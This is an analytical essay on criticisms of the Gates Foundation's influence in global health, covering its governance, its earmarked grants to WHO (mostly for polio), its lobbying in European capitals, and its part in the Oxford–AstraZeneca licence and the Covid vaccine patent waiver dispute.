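# Criticisms of the Gates Foundation's influence on global health, pandemic policy and AI

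## How the foundation became a power in global health, and the first criticisms, 2000 to 2019

The Gates Foundation, based in Seattle, is the largest private funder of global health. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and his then wife, Melinda French Gates, gave it its present form in 2000. It pays for vaccines, drug research, disease control, farming programmes and schools, mostly through grants to universities, charities, companies and international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. Few of its critics deny that this work has saved lives. Their objection is that its money gives it the power to shape what public institutions work on, while the people affected cannot remove or overrule it.

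The foundation has a very large amount of money for a private body. In May 2025 Gates announced that he would give away virtually all his wealth through it over the next 20 years. Its endowment was then roughly $77 billion, according to Undark's *The Gates Foundation's Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews*. The Independent reported that the foundation plans to spend $200 billion and then close in 2045. In January 2026 the board approved a budget of about $9 billion for the year, the largest so far, and capped running costs at $1.25 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the cap will mean cutting up to 500 of 2,375 posts by 2030.

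The investor Warren Buffett, whose fortune was one of the two behind the foundation, began giving it shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, in 2006. By the foundation's own count, his gifts came to more than $47 billion. In July 2026 he left it out of his midyear gift for the first time in two decades. He died on 1 December 2026, and his remaining shares will go to four foundations tied to his family by the end of 2034 (Hanson, 2026, *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*). Under a 2024 plan, his three children would have had about ten years after his death to distribute the money by unanimous vote. His July 2026 statement replaced that deadline with a fixed date and named the four recipients (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice*). Neither plan set anything aside for the Gates Foundation, so the $200 billion will have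 to come from the endowment, its returns and Gates himself.

### Who decides

For most of its history, the foundation's three trustees were Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett. After the couple announced their divorce in 2021, the foundation looked for outsiders, and in January 2022 it named four new board members, including its chief executive, Mark Suzman. Fortune (2022) reported that the co-chairs would keep additional authority. French Gates left in 2024. In January 2026 the foundation added Sri Mulyani Indrawati, a former finance minister of Indonesia, to the board (Gates Foundation, 2026). The other members were Gates, Suzman, Ashish Dhawan, Helene Gayle, Strive Masiyiwa, Thomas Tierney and Minouche Shafik, who was on leave to advise the British prime minister.

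The Gates Foundation's board members have careers and reputations of their own, and on paper they have real powers. Under the foundation's *Board Governing Principles*, certified in January 2025, only the board can approve the annual budget and the four-year plan, or appoint and dismiss the chief executive. But a majority counts only if it includes the chair, so either Gates or the other members can block a budget. The chair is the foundation's trustee, now Gates, who appoints the independent members for terms of up to three years and alone can amend the rules. The board has no authority over the separate trust that holds the endowment.

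### Gavi, the Global Fund and an older model

Much of the foundation's influence in global health comes through institutions it helped start. In 1999 it pledged $750 million to launch Gavi, an alliance that pools donors' money to buy vaccines for poor countries. Pooling allows orders large and predictable enough for manufacturers to build capacity and cut prices, which no single poor country could place alone. The foundation has a permanent seat on Gavi's board, as do WHO, the UN children's agency UNICEF and the World Bank. It was also an early donor to the Global Fund, which opened in 2002 to finance programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Private foundations as a group have one of the 20 voting seats on the Global Fund's board. Developing countries and civil society groups have ten, and a decision needs two-thirds support in both the donor bloc and the recipient bloc.

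The Gates Foundation has one vote in 20 at the Global Fund, so critics who say it controls the fund overstate their case. Its power is better described as agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions an institution works on rather than controlling its decisions. Founding money buys much of this influence because it settles the institution's purpose before anybody votes. Oddly, the Global Fund gives recipients far more say than the foundation gives them in its own affairs.

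At WHO, by contrast, only member states vote. Its income comes partly from assessed contributions, which are dues based on each member's wealth and population, and partly from voluntary contributions from states, foundations and others. Much of the voluntary money is earmarked, meaning that WHO may spend it only on purposes the donor has named. The foundation's gifts are usually earmarked.

Private philanthropy shaped international health long before the Gates Foundation. The historian Anne-Emanuelle Birn and her co-author Judith Richter compare it with the Rockefeller Foundation, which was created in 1913 with an oil fortune and ran campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and malaria for decades before WHO existed. In their account, the Rockefeller Foundation preferred diseases that a technical tool could attack within a fixed time and largely left poverty and working conditions alone,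 and public agencies later inherited this preference. They also write that the Rockefeller Foundation pressed governments to take responsibility for public health, while the Gates Foundation has favoured partnerships that give companies a say in decisions. The precedent shows that private money can set a lasting pattern in international health. It is weaker evidence that the pattern was bad, because nobody can observe what the agencies would have done without it.

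### Philanthrocapitalism and its defenders

The Gates approach is usually called philanthrocapitalism, meaning giving run like a business, with measurable targets, market methods and partnerships with companies. Admirers coined the word, but mostly critics use it now. The journalist Matthew Bishop and the economist Michael Green made it the title of a 2008 book and promised in the subtitle that the rich could save the world.

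Defenders of the foundation argue that it is useful because it has no customers or voters to satisfy, so it can take risks that companies and governments avoid. Drug companies have little reason to develop a malaria vaccine for families who cannot pay, and a health minister facing an election has little reason to fund a trial that may fail in twelve years' time. The political theorist Rob Reich, who is otherwise sceptical of large foundations, accepts in *Just Giving* (2018) that this kind of long-term experiment could justify the place of such foundations in a democracy, provided that the public later gets to choose among the results.

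A more modest defence compares the foundation's giving with other ways billionaires spend their money. The political scientist Jeremy Youde told Undark that the foundation's accountability and transparency deserve criticism, but that he would still rather see Gates spend on health than on "massive superyachts". Hardly any of the critics want Gates to stop giving, so this defence doesn't address their main complaint. They want the same money to be controlled differently or collected as taxes.

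### The accountability argument

Accountability means having to answer to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences. The argument that the foundation lacks it has several steps, some stronger than others.

Critics can accept that Gates may give his own money to whatever he likes and still argue that tax relief makes the foundation's spending partly a public matter. In the United States, a donor who gives shares to a foundation avoids tax on their rise in value, the shares are exempt from estate tax, and the foundation pays very little tax on its investment income. The first large academic critique, *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* by Stuckler, Basu and McKee (2011), makes this argument on the grounds that the state has given up revenue it could have put into public programmes. The sociologist Linsey McGoey adds that such giving erodes support for government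 spending itself.

This step is sound, but it gives a claim to American taxpayers rather than to the people abroad whom the grants affect. Americans bear the loss of tax revenue, so they may ask what they got in return, and they can do so through Congress. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a 10 percent tax on the investment income of foundations with assets above $5 billion, but the Senate removed it. A mother in Malawi has no share in the lost revenue and no representative in Congress, so her claim has to rest on the third step, public effects. Grants influence which diseases her country's clinics can treat and which products researchers develop, and they can draw scarce health workers from one programme to another.

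Stuckler and colleagues write that foundations stand outside the usual boundaries of democracy, and that poor communities have no automatic feedback mechanism for influencing them. But Malawians do not elect the US Congress or the British Parliament either, and both have sent a great deal of aid. In 2025 the American government, which does answer to voters, dismantled its aid agency and cut its AIDS programme. Undark put the gap left by that year's cuts and withdrawals at $10 billion or more. Accountability to the donor's own voters did not protect patients abroad. The critics therefore have to argue for accountability to the people affected, a standard that most government aid also fails.

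Finally, it is hard to opt out of the foundation's influence. A government can formally refuse a grant, but a poor one gives up a great deal by doing so, and its patients cannot make that choice for themselves. Researchers are in a similar position when one funder dominates their field. Youde calls grantees' reluctance to criticise the foundation the "Bill Chill". Its extent is hard to measure because there is no record of the criticism people withhold. It is evidently not total, since David McCoy, a public health researcher who has criticised the foundation for more than fifteen years, works at an institute that has taken its money.

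The foundation does face some outside checks. In 2024 Kenya granted it diplomatic-style privileges, apparently including immunity from legal action over its work there. The country's High Court suspended the privileges that November, and the foundation said it would move away from the agreement. This was accountability in the full sense, because a court in an affected country demanded reasons and imposed a consequence, but it applied only to the foundation's legal status and not to its choice of programmes.

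The foundation's internal checks have a weaker record on Gates himself. It hired the law firm WilmerHale to review its dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. WilmerHale (2026) found that foundation leaders and staff met Epstein about 30 times from 2011 to 2014. The review found no payments to Epstein and no knowledge of his continuing crimes, but it also found that staff gave repeated warnings, which reached Gates while the contact continued.

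### What the first studies counted

In 2009, McCoy and colleagues published an analysis in the *Lancet* of 1,094 global health grants, worth just under $9 billion, that the foundation had awarded between 1998 and 2007. Twenty organisations received 65 percent of the money. About 40 percent went to supranational bodies such as Gavi and the World Bank, and about half went to recipients in the United States. Roughly a third paid for basic science or technology development, mainly for vaccines and microbicides. McCoy told Undark that the overwhelming number of grantees were in the global North and called the approach "quite reductive and technologically focused".

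A grantee's location is a poor guide to who benefits from the grant. Gavi has its offices in Geneva and buys vaccines for children in Chad, and an American university may run its trials in Kenya. The figures are much better evidence of who designs the work and builds careers and institutions from it, and there the imbalance was plain.

Two years later, Stuckler and colleagues used the same grant totals and traced the money back to the foundation's endowment. They also reported that more than 97 percent of the foundation's global health spending went to infectious disease and less than 3 percent to chronic conditions such as heart disease and diabetes, which cause over half of deaths in low- and middle-income countries. A defender would reply that infections kill mostly the young and that vaccines are cheap. Those are reasonable grounds for favoring infectious disease, but it was still a choice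 made by the founders.

Their main subject was conflicts of interest. In 2010 the foundation's trust held about $620 million of shares in McDonald's and $510 million in Coca-Cola, and half of its stock portfolio was in Berkshire Hathaway, Coca-Cola's largest shareholder. Buffett had sat on Coca-Cola's board until 2006, Gates sat on Berkshire's, and other foundation leaders and affiliates held or had held posts at companies including Merck, Novartis, Kraft and Unilever. The foundation also put $7.5 million into an $11.5 million project that brought mango and passion fruit farmers into Coca-Cola's supply chain. The foundation's conflict-of-interest policy required employees to disclose many outside interests and to step back from affected grants, but it exempted holdings in Berkshire and Microsoft from disclosure.

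Some of these findings are less alarming than they look. The trust owned 0.44 percent of Coca-Cola directly and 3.19 percent of Berkshire, which owned 8.68 percent of Coca-Cola, so its total stake was about 0.7 percent. The paper's forecast that the foundation would soon be the largest stakeholder in Coca-Cola and Kraft did not come true. In 2009 the trust had also sold large holdings in drug companies, including 8.1 million Merck shares. Stuckler and colleagues acknowledge that they could observe money and overlapping posts but could not assess whether these had led to any particular decision. They documented a risk that the foundation's disclosure rules did not fully cover, but no case of a corrupted grant.

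### The foundation's reply, and whether results settle it

Suzman responded to the general complaint in his 2023 annual letter. He conceded that the foundation's money, voice and power to convene give it access that many others lack, and said it would keep using that influence where it saw a way to save lives. He denied that it sets the world's agenda, arguing that it works towards the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted at the United Nations in 2015. The denial is less convincing than the concession, because the goals come with 169 targets and almost any health programme serves one of them. When the foundation picks a handful of those targets and puts billions behind them, that is a form of agenda-setting.

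The foundation cites its public database of grants, which lists amounts, dates and recipients, as evidence of its transparency. Marlee Tichenor, an anthropologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Undark that the database leaves out who took part in a decision and how the grantee spent the money, both of which government agencies and the World Bank report.

The strongest evidence in the foundation's favor is the number of deaths that vaccines have prevented. Xiang Li and colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* in 2021 that vaccination against ten diseases had prevented 37 million deaths in 98 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2019. Gavi supported much of that vaccination. The foundation cannot take credit for all 37 million, because governments paid for most of the health workers and clinics. The estimate also assumes that without the vaccination programs there would have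 been none of these vaccines, though many countries were giving the measles vaccine long before 2000. Even a small share of 37 million is still an enormous good, and McCoy himself grants that the improvements, looked at narrowly, are hard to dispute.

Critics also ask who produces such figures. Gavi and the foundation funded the modelling group behind this estimate. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington is now a leading source of estimates of death and disability worldwide, and Stuckler and colleagues reported that the foundation provided $105 million to start it. So one donor helps choose the programmes, pays for them, and pays for much of the data others use to judge them. This does not make the data false, and rival researchers regularly criticise the methods, which are public. The worry is more about what gets counted. Deaths that a vaccine prevents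 are easier to model than the benefits of a working district hospital, so relying on such estimates may shift the field towards work whose benefits are easy to model.

Good results answer part of the objection about accountability. In a 2016 article on the foundation, the political scientist Sophie Harman treats its position as a problem of legitimacy, asking on what grounds others accept the authority of a body that none of them elected. A record of success is one such ground, and it gives health ministries a sensible reason to cooperate. It also means that more would be lost if a reform reduced the foundation's giving. But accountability concerns what happens when a programme goes wrong or is no longer useful, and past success does not provide a way to deal with either.

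Health agencies once aimed to eradicate polio by 2000, but it remains endemic in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Tichenor doubts that eradication is still worth the money and labour, and would rather see the effort go into control where the need is greatest. Many experts disagree with her. WHO's member states adopted the eradication goal in 1988, before the foundation existed. If Tichenor is right, those states can vote to change the goal, but they have no vote on how the foundation spends its money.

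## Money and access at WHO and in European capitals, 2000 to 2026

WHO's member states once controlled most of its money as well as its goals. In the early 1970s, about three-quarters of its income came from assessed contributions, the compulsory dues that members pay. Dues vary by country. For the two-year 2022–23 budget, the United States owed $219.3 million and Belize owed $9,970. WHO can spend dues on anything in the programme its members have approved, so governments together decided, at least formally, how to use most of the budget.

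WHO's members gave up this control themselves, before the Gates Foundation existed. Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023), in *Flexibly funding WHO?*, trace the change to two decisions by WHO's annual assembly. In the early 1980s the assembly froze dues in real terms, so they rose only with inflation. In 1993 it ended the inflation adjustment too. Voluntary contributions had already overtaken dues by then and kept growing.

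One reason governments preferred voluntary contributions to dues was that they could choose what the money paid for, whereas dues gave them one vote on the whole programme. *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization and the political economy* (Reddy, Mazhar and Lencucha, 2018) reports that the United States pushed for more voluntary money and that some donors suspected WHO of mismanagement. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general at the time, found higher funding "hard to sell" to parliaments and the public.

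Members' dues now supply a small share of WHO's money, but published figures for that share vary because people divide the dues by different totals. Dues of roughly $960 million per two-year budget came to 12 percent of the $8 billion WHO received in 2020–21, 16 percent of the $5.8 billion its members had approved for those years, and 22 percent of the core budget for 2022–23. The common statement that WHO gets about 90 percent of its money from voluntary contributions is based on money received, which Covid donations had increased.

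### How earmarking works without orders

About 90 percent of WHO's voluntary money is earmarked, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. WHO's members approve a work programme that runs from cancer to outbreak response, and its staff then look for donors to pay for most of it. In 2021 WHO signed 1,300 separate funding agreements. Programmes that donors like are funded quickly, while others start late or stay small. Dues are hard to use for closing these gaps because they already cover 95 percent of staff costs in the core budget, as voluntary money is too unpredictable to pay salaries. Staff also spend increasing amounts of time seeking donations, which gives them a reason to propose work that donors would fund.

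During the pandemic, in 2020–21, WHO took in $2.2 billion more than its members had budgeted, but Iwunna and colleagues found that none of the extra went to its core programmes. Nobody had decided against funding those programmes. Chan had described the general problem in 2014, when she called her budget "driven by what I call donor interests" (quoted in Gigafact's *Is the Gates Foundation the largest non-government funder*, 2020).

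Most of those donors are governments. Private philanthropies together gave 17 percent of voluntary contributions in 2020, down from 24 percent in 2016. Earmarking is also older than the foundation. M'ikanatha and Welliver (2021), in *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era*, note that by 1994 donors were already tying their gifts to free-standing programmes inside WHO and sitting on the committees that ran them. The foundation joined a system that rich countries had built and became its second-largest funder.

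### What the foundation paid for

Two London researchers, Kennedy and Thakrar, counted the foundation's part of this money in *Who's leading WHO?*, published in *BMJ Global Health* in October 2025. They picked out the grants to WHO from the more than 36,000 in the foundation's public database and sorted them by disease, issue and activity. Between 2000 and 2024 the foundation made 640 grants to WHO worth $5.5 billion, about 6.4 percent of everything it gave away. The amounts below come from BMJ Group's *Over half of Gates Foundation grants to WHO have targeted polio* and from CIDRAP. Much polio work consists of vaccination, so the categories overlap and the amounts do not add up to a total.

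| Purpose of the grants to WHO, 2000–2024 | Amount | Share of $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | 82% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | 58% |
| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | 53% |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $296.9 million | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240.2 million | 4.4% |
| Nutrition | $70.7 million | 1.3% |
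| Cervical cancer | $58.5 million | 1.1% |
| Smoking | $51.8 million | 0.9% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

Kennedy and Thakrar also put the share for non-communicable diseases, which cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide, at under 1 percent. The share would be larger, though still small, if it included spending on smoking, cervical cancer and nutrition, which together received $181 million, or a little over 3 percent. Smoking is among the main causes of heart and lung disease. The cervical cancer money went largely to vaccines against the virus that causes the disease, so it could arguably be counted under infections.

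The low sums for malaria and HIV are weaker evidence of the foundation's interests, because it has other ways to pay for that work, including the Global Fund. The table is better evidence of what the foundation wanted from WHO in particular, which was mostly polio eradication.

From 2010 to 2023 the foundation supplied 9.5 percent of WHO's revenue, but in 2022 and 2023 it supplied 56.5 percent of WHO's money for polio. It is therefore a minor funder of WHO as a whole and the dominant funder of one of its largest programmes. If the foundation left, WHO would lose about a tenth of its income, which would hurt but which other donors might cover. The polio programme would lose more than half of its money at once, so its director has good reason to care what the foundation thinks, even if the foundation never makes a demand.

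An objection to the 0.7 percent figure for health systems is that polio money also pays for other health work. *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems' resilience* (Tediosi, Villa and colleagues, 2024) shows that it supports disease surveillance, routine immunisation and outbreak response. Three of the paper's five authors worked on WHO's plan for winding down the polio effort, so they know the programme well and have a stake in its reputation. Their evidence makes the gap in health systems look smaller, but it also points to a new dependence on polio money. In Afghanistan and South Sudan, yearly funds from the international polio initiative equalled more than a third of government health spending. The foundation paid about 35 percent of the initiative's budget in 2020. When polio funding ends, those countries will have to find new money for the other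 health work it supported.

### What WHO would have done otherwise

Grant records cannot show what WHO would have done if the same money had come without conditions. Kennedy and Thakrar argue that donors' preferences leave "pockets of poverty" in WHO's budget wherever no large funder takes an interest, and the sums for sanitation fit that description. But WHO's member states chose polio eradication themselves, and they might have spent flexible money on infectious diseases too.

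*One step forward, one step sideways?* (2010) compares spending from WHO's regular budget, which is funded by members' dues, with spending from voluntary contributions in Africa and the Western Pacific. In both regions, infectious disease received a much larger share of spending than its share of death and disability, and the imbalance was greater for voluntary contributions than for dues. This suggests that donors amplified a preference members already had. The comparison is limited to these two regions and does not separate the Gates Foundation from other donors.

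The same paper cites a calculation that, from 1996 to 2003, 42 major donors gave almost $2,500 for every year of healthy life lost to polio and 58 cents for every year lost to acute respiratory infections. The foundation was new or absent for much of that period, so it did not create the imbalance. The ratio is also unfair to any eradication campaign, because spending per case has to rise sharply as cases approach zero, and most of the benefit comes after the last case. Health Policy Watch put the number of wild polio cases reported worldwide by 22 October 2025 at 38. Spending per case cannot resolve the dispute over whether eliminating the last few is worth the cost.

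### Who is to blame for the dependence

The foundation told CIDRAP in October 2025 that governments have the main responsibility for funding and leading WHO. It described its own contribution as a small share, which it hoped would shrink as governments paid more. WHO replied that the partnership had saved millions of lives and that building capacity in one area of health can help other areas.

Kennedy and Thakrar, quoted by BMJ Group, largely agree with the foundation about the cause. They blame member states for failing over four decades to raise dues in line with WHO's needs. Chris Elias, who ran the foundation's global development work, had made the same argument in 2021, according to Swissinfo's *Does Bill Gates have too much influence in the WHO?* He said members gave WHO more to do every year on an effectively flat budget. He also conceded that some parts of WHO are better supported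 than others because the foundation doesn't have a strategy for everything, and called this a vulnerability for WHO's governing body to fix.

This defence is right that the freeze on dues leaves WHO needing voluntary money, but it doesn't explain why the foundation attaches conditions to what it gives. In an earlier version of their study, with data to 2022, Kennedy and Thakrar found that all the foundation's grants to WHO were earmarked. WHO has an account for voluntary money without conditions, which took in $285 million in 2020–21, and the foundation could pay into it without waiting for any government. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law who thinks the foundation does a great deal of good, called for this kind of giving, as well as higher dues, in the Swissinfo article. The foundation might answer that it can't measure what untied money achieves, or that moving money out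 of polio would harm children's health, but those are reasons to keep some earmarks and hardly justify earmarking every grant.

Government delegates who spoke to Politico voiced no particular concern about Gates's influence, though some academics and charities were worried, according to the summary in KFF's *Meet the world's most powerful doctor*. The delegates' lack of concern is weak evidence that his influence is harmless, since the foundation's funding makes it easier for their governments to keep dues low.

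### Meetings and grants in London, Paris and Berlin

Europe provides more than half of the world's official aid, and the foundation has spent fifteen years building relations with its donor governments. It opened an office in London in 2010 and one in Berlin in 2018. De Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton (2025) assembled the public records of this work in *The Gates Foundation’s network diplomacy in European donor countries*. They use "network diplomacy" to mean that the foundation deals with officials directly and also funds the charities, universities and newspapers around them.

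In Britain, the Gates Foundation had at least 37 meetings with ministers or the most senior civil servants from 2020 to 2023, including eight with the prime minister of the day. In France, Bill and Melinda Gates met presidents and ministers at least 16 times between 2010 and 2023. Germany publishes no comparable records, but the foundation declared in the German lobbying register that it spent €4.1 million on representing its interests there in 2023, and it accredited 26 staff to deal with politicians. Members of the European Commission and their offices held 98 meetings with the foundation between 2015 and June 2024.

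Few charities could get eight meetings with a prime minister in four years. But the British figures cover the pandemic, when ministers had obvious reasons to meet a large funder of vaccines, and the researchers did not count meetings with drug companies or other aid groups for comparison. Governments also sought contact themselves. Before the 2011 Cannes summit, President Sarkozy asked Gates to write a report on financing development. The records show regular access to senior leaders, but not what anyone said or who persuaded whom.

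The researchers then looked at 261 grants that the foundation had labelled as policy and advocacy, made to 114 organisations in the three countries between 2007 and 2024. They put the total at over $400 million, but their figures for Britain ($267 million), Germany ($81 million) and France ($33 million) add up to $381 million, or about $21 million a year. This probably understates the foundation's funding for advocacy, because it gave another $258 million to the Washington headquarters of the ONE Campaign, which passes some of its funds to European offices.

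Some recipients depend on the foundation's money far more than WHO does. Focus 2030, a French group that promotes the UN's development goals, started in 2017 with a foundation grant and has drawn more than 90 percent of its budget from the foundation since 2018. The German population charity DSW got more than a quarter of its 2021 budget from the foundation, and the head of the foundation's Berlin office sits on DSW's board of trustees. The foundation has also funded newspaper reporting on development and health, giving $12 million to *The Guardian* and $6 million to *Le Monde*. It gave the British think tank ODI two grants worth $12 million for work that included producing "compelling and well substantiated development success stories". A think tank can do honest work on such terms, but the work starts from the assumption that there are successes to find, and ODI does not appear to have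 received a similar sum to look for failures.

None of this appears to have broken any rules. US law bars private foundations from lobbying the US government on specific legislation, with several exceptions. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues judge that the European grants comply with that law.

Most of the grants had a broad purpose, such as raising support for foreign aid, and they have had poor results. Many large donor countries have cut their aid budgets sharply since 2023, which suggests that the foundation cannot steer European governments as easily as some critics suppose. The cuts might have been deeper without its efforts, and it may still have influenced where the remaining money went, but the study could not test either possibility. The study quotes Jeff Raikes, a former chief executive of the foundation, who told British MPs that in a good exchange of ideas it is sometimes hard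 to say who influenced whom.

### Eleven interviews in Germany

For *Private capital in a public field*, Gerdkamp, Luetke Lanfer and Saint (2026) approached 29 people who work on global health in Germany and interviewed 11 of them in June and July 2025. The questions covered large international foundations, mainly the Gates Foundation and the British Wellcome Trust. The interviewees came from government, universities, charities, companies and the foundations themselves.

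Interviewees in every group described the foundations as a source of stability, bringing money and persistence when public budgets were shrinking. One foundation representative said that Germany would have been less committed without the foundations' constant pressure. Interviewees also said that the foundations had narrowed the focus of global health. Work with measurable targets, especially on infectious disease, found support easily, while workforce training, patients' rights and the social causes of illness became marginal. The same grant can have both effects, because a funder that sustains a programme through budget cuts is supporting the work it prefers.

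A government official described "a self-sustaining industry" in which the foundation pays into the Global Fund, the fund pays charities, and the charities campaign for governments to give more to the fund. Someone from the private sector said that when a grant pays for 20 colleagues, "You take the money and you swallow critique", but added that this was a problem of the whole sector. The second remark is unusually direct testimony of the "Bill Chill" among grantees.

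Some of the people who declined to be interviewed feared that colleagues would recognise their views or that taking part would harm them professionally. They included people at foundations as well as in government, so fear of losing a Gates grant can't be the whole explanation. The study by Gerdkamp and colleagues began as a master's thesis and includes only 11 interviews, so it can show that such experiences exist but not how common they are. Only two of the nine government officials they approached agreed to talk, so the evidence is weakest on whether the foundations changed public decisions.

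Several interviewees thought the critics had cause and effect backwards, and that the foundations matter so much because states pay too little. One charity worker asked instead why anybody needs a Gates Foundation when governments could tax the same wealth and spend it themselves.

### After the American withdrawal

President Trump ordered the United States out of WHO on 20 January 2025, and the government declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026. The United States left without paying $260.6 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. According to Health Policy Watch, WHO's director-general argues that the other members need not treat the departure as legally binding until the United States pays.

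According to Swissinfo, the United States had agreed to provide about $988 million for 2024–25, or 14 percent of WHO's funding. WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to about $4.2 billion and reduced its staff by a quarter. In *A Lean World Health Organization for the Global Good*, Baker, Bonnifield and Madan Keller (2025) put the remaining funding gap at $1.5 billion in July 2025. By February 2026 the gap had fallen to about $640 million, or 15 percent of the budget, according to Health Policy Watch's *Want to Become the Next WHO Director-General?*. In May, according to Chatham House's *Global health reform cannot wait for a new world order* (2026), the gap left by the United States was still $600 million.

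Swissinfo pointed out in 2021 that an American exit would make the foundation WHO's largest donor. The foundation's share of WHO's income can now rise even if its giving does not, but its grants are too small to replace the American money. In 2025 it awarded WHO $258.6 million in 38 grants, more than it gave any other recipient, according to Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025*. That is about half of what the United States had been providing each year, and some of the grants may be spread over several years. The largest, for $60 million, was again for polio. About a quarter of the American money was dues, which WHO could spend as it liked, and earmarked grants cannot replace those.

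In 2022, before the withdrawal, the member states agreed on the main remedy, which is to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the core budget. CIDRAP gives the deadline as the 2030–31 budget, while Iwunna and colleagues, who wrote soon after the decision, gave 2028–29. The full increase would bring dues to about $2.2 billion per two-year budget, but the plan assumed that the United States would keep paying its share, which had been about 23 percent. If nobody takes over that share, dues would reach roughly $1.7 billion, or about 40 percent of the reduced budget, which would still be a large improvement.

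WHO's next director-general will inherit the plan. One candidate, Indonesia's health minister Budi Gunadi Sadikin, told CNA in November 2026 that countries must pay more (*Countries must pay more towards WHO*, 2026). He also wants WHO to rethink what it spends money on before seeking new donors.

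## The dispute over Covid vaccine patents and the pandemic rules that followed, 2020 to 2026

The most public dispute over Bill Gates's influence on health policy took place at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where only governments are members. On 2 October 2020, India and South Africa asked WTO members to suspend some of their shared rules on intellectual property so that more factories could make Covid vaccines, tests and treatments. Gates argued against the proposal. Twenty months later, members agreed to a far narrower suspension, and some campaigners still hold him responsible for that outcome.

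### What the waiver would have suspended

The rules come from a WTO agreement called TRIPS, which requires members to grant patents and protect several other kinds of intellectual property. A patent lets its owner stop others from making an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. TRIPS already lets a government override a patent by issuing a compulsory licence, which allows another firm to make the product without the owner's consent as long as the owner is paid a fee. But under Article 31 that firm must supply mainly its home market, so the licence does little to help a neighbouring country with no factory.

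A second vaccine maker needs more than permission to use a patent. Companies keep many details of their production process as trade secrets, which patents don't disclose. They also give regulators trial results that TRIPS protects from unfair commercial use, and a second maker that cannot rely on those results may have to repeat the trials. It also needs technology transfer, in which the first maker shares its know-how and materials and trains the second maker's staff.

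The TRIPS waiver, as India and South Africa first proposed it, covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information, which includes trade secrets and regulatory data. It would have freed governments from the duty to enforce these rights on Covid products. It could not have forced companies to teach rivals how to make them, so governments needed other means for that, such as conditions on the public money they gave vaccine developers. Rachel Cohen of the non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, quoted in Scientific American's *In Shocking Move, U.S. Backs Waiving Patents on COVID Vaccines*, described removing patents as the first of three steps, followed by sharing knowledge and investing heavily in factories.

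### Oxford's licence to AstraZeneca

Before the waiver reached the WTO, the foundation had influenced how one major vaccine came to market. Scientists at Oxford University's Jenner Institute designed the vaccine in January 2020 and recruited manufacturers in several countries, including the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by doses. None had exclusive rights, and the Jenner Institute's director, Adrian Hill, said in April that he did not believe in exclusive licences during a pandemic. On 30 April, Oxford and its spin-off company Vaccitech announced a deal with AstraZeneca, which described its licence as exclusive.

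KFF Health News' *They Pledged to Donate Rights to Their COVID Vaccine* reports that Oxford dropped its open-licence plan after the foundation urged it to find a large partner. It quotes a transcript of Gates speaking to reporters on 3 June 2020, in which he said "We went to Oxford" and recalled telling the scientists that "you really need to team up". Sarah Gilbert, who led the vaccine's design, told Bloomberg that her team badly needed money and reluctantly agreed to the deal after a call with the foundation, according to Logically Facts' *Oxford backed off from its open license pledge*.

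Chris Elias, the foundation official who later defended its grants to WHO, said in April 2021 that the foundation had discussed with Oxford the importance of working with a multinational company, but he denied that it took part in the licence negotiations. These accounts are compatible, and the foundation does not ask for an exclusive licence in any of them. Ken Shadlen, an expert on drug patents, suggested to KFF Health News that AstraZeneca may have demanded one. Garrison (2020), in *How the ‘Oxford’ Covid-19 vaccine became the ‘AstraZeneca’ Covid-19 vaccine*, names two other people who reportedly persuaded the scientists: an AstraZeneca executive and John Bell, an Oxford professor who had sat on the company's scientific advisory board.

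It is hard to say whether exclusivity reduced supply. AstraZeneca promised to take no profit during the pandemic and passed the vaccine to manufacturers in countries including Brazil, Argentina and South Korea, while the Serum Institute made hundreds of millions of doses. An open licence might have attracted more firms, but each would still have needed Oxford's help to start production, and a university has few people to send. The harm to accountability was clearer. The British government had put £84 million into the vaccine, yet MSF UK complained in *Governments must demand pharma make all COVID-19 vaccine licensing deals public* that the licence was still secret and that AstraZeneca could declare the pandemic over from July 2021 and then raise its prices.

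### April and May 2021

Elias made the foundation's case against the waiver at an event in Geneva on 14 April 2021. He conceded that patents might sometimes be a problem, but said the bigger problem was completing enough technology transfers to make good, cheap vaccines at scale. He doubted that a waiver would bring doses sooner. He also said that the foundation "hasn't been very involved" in the waiver talks and that he was not aware of it trying to influence anyone's position (Lustig Vijay and Fletcher, 2021, *Gates Foundation*).

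Gates was blunter in an interview with Sky News on 25 April. "The thing that's holding things back in this case is not intellectual property," he said, according to the fuller transcript that GeekWire published. He argued that no vaccine factory with regulatory approval was idle and that every new production process needed careful safety checks.

Two days later Gates met Katherine Tai, the US trade representative, by video. Her office's *Readout of Ambassador Katherine Tai’s virtual meeting with Bill Gates* (USTR, 2021) lists the waiver among the topics but does not describe his argument. Cheney's *Gates Foundation reverses course on COVID-19 vaccine patents* (2021) reported that he argued for protecting the patents. If so, he contradicted Elias's assurance less than two weeks after Elias gave it. Gates may have been giving only his own view, but the readout identifies him as the foundation's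 co-chair, and a trade official could hardly be expected to separate his view from the foundation's.

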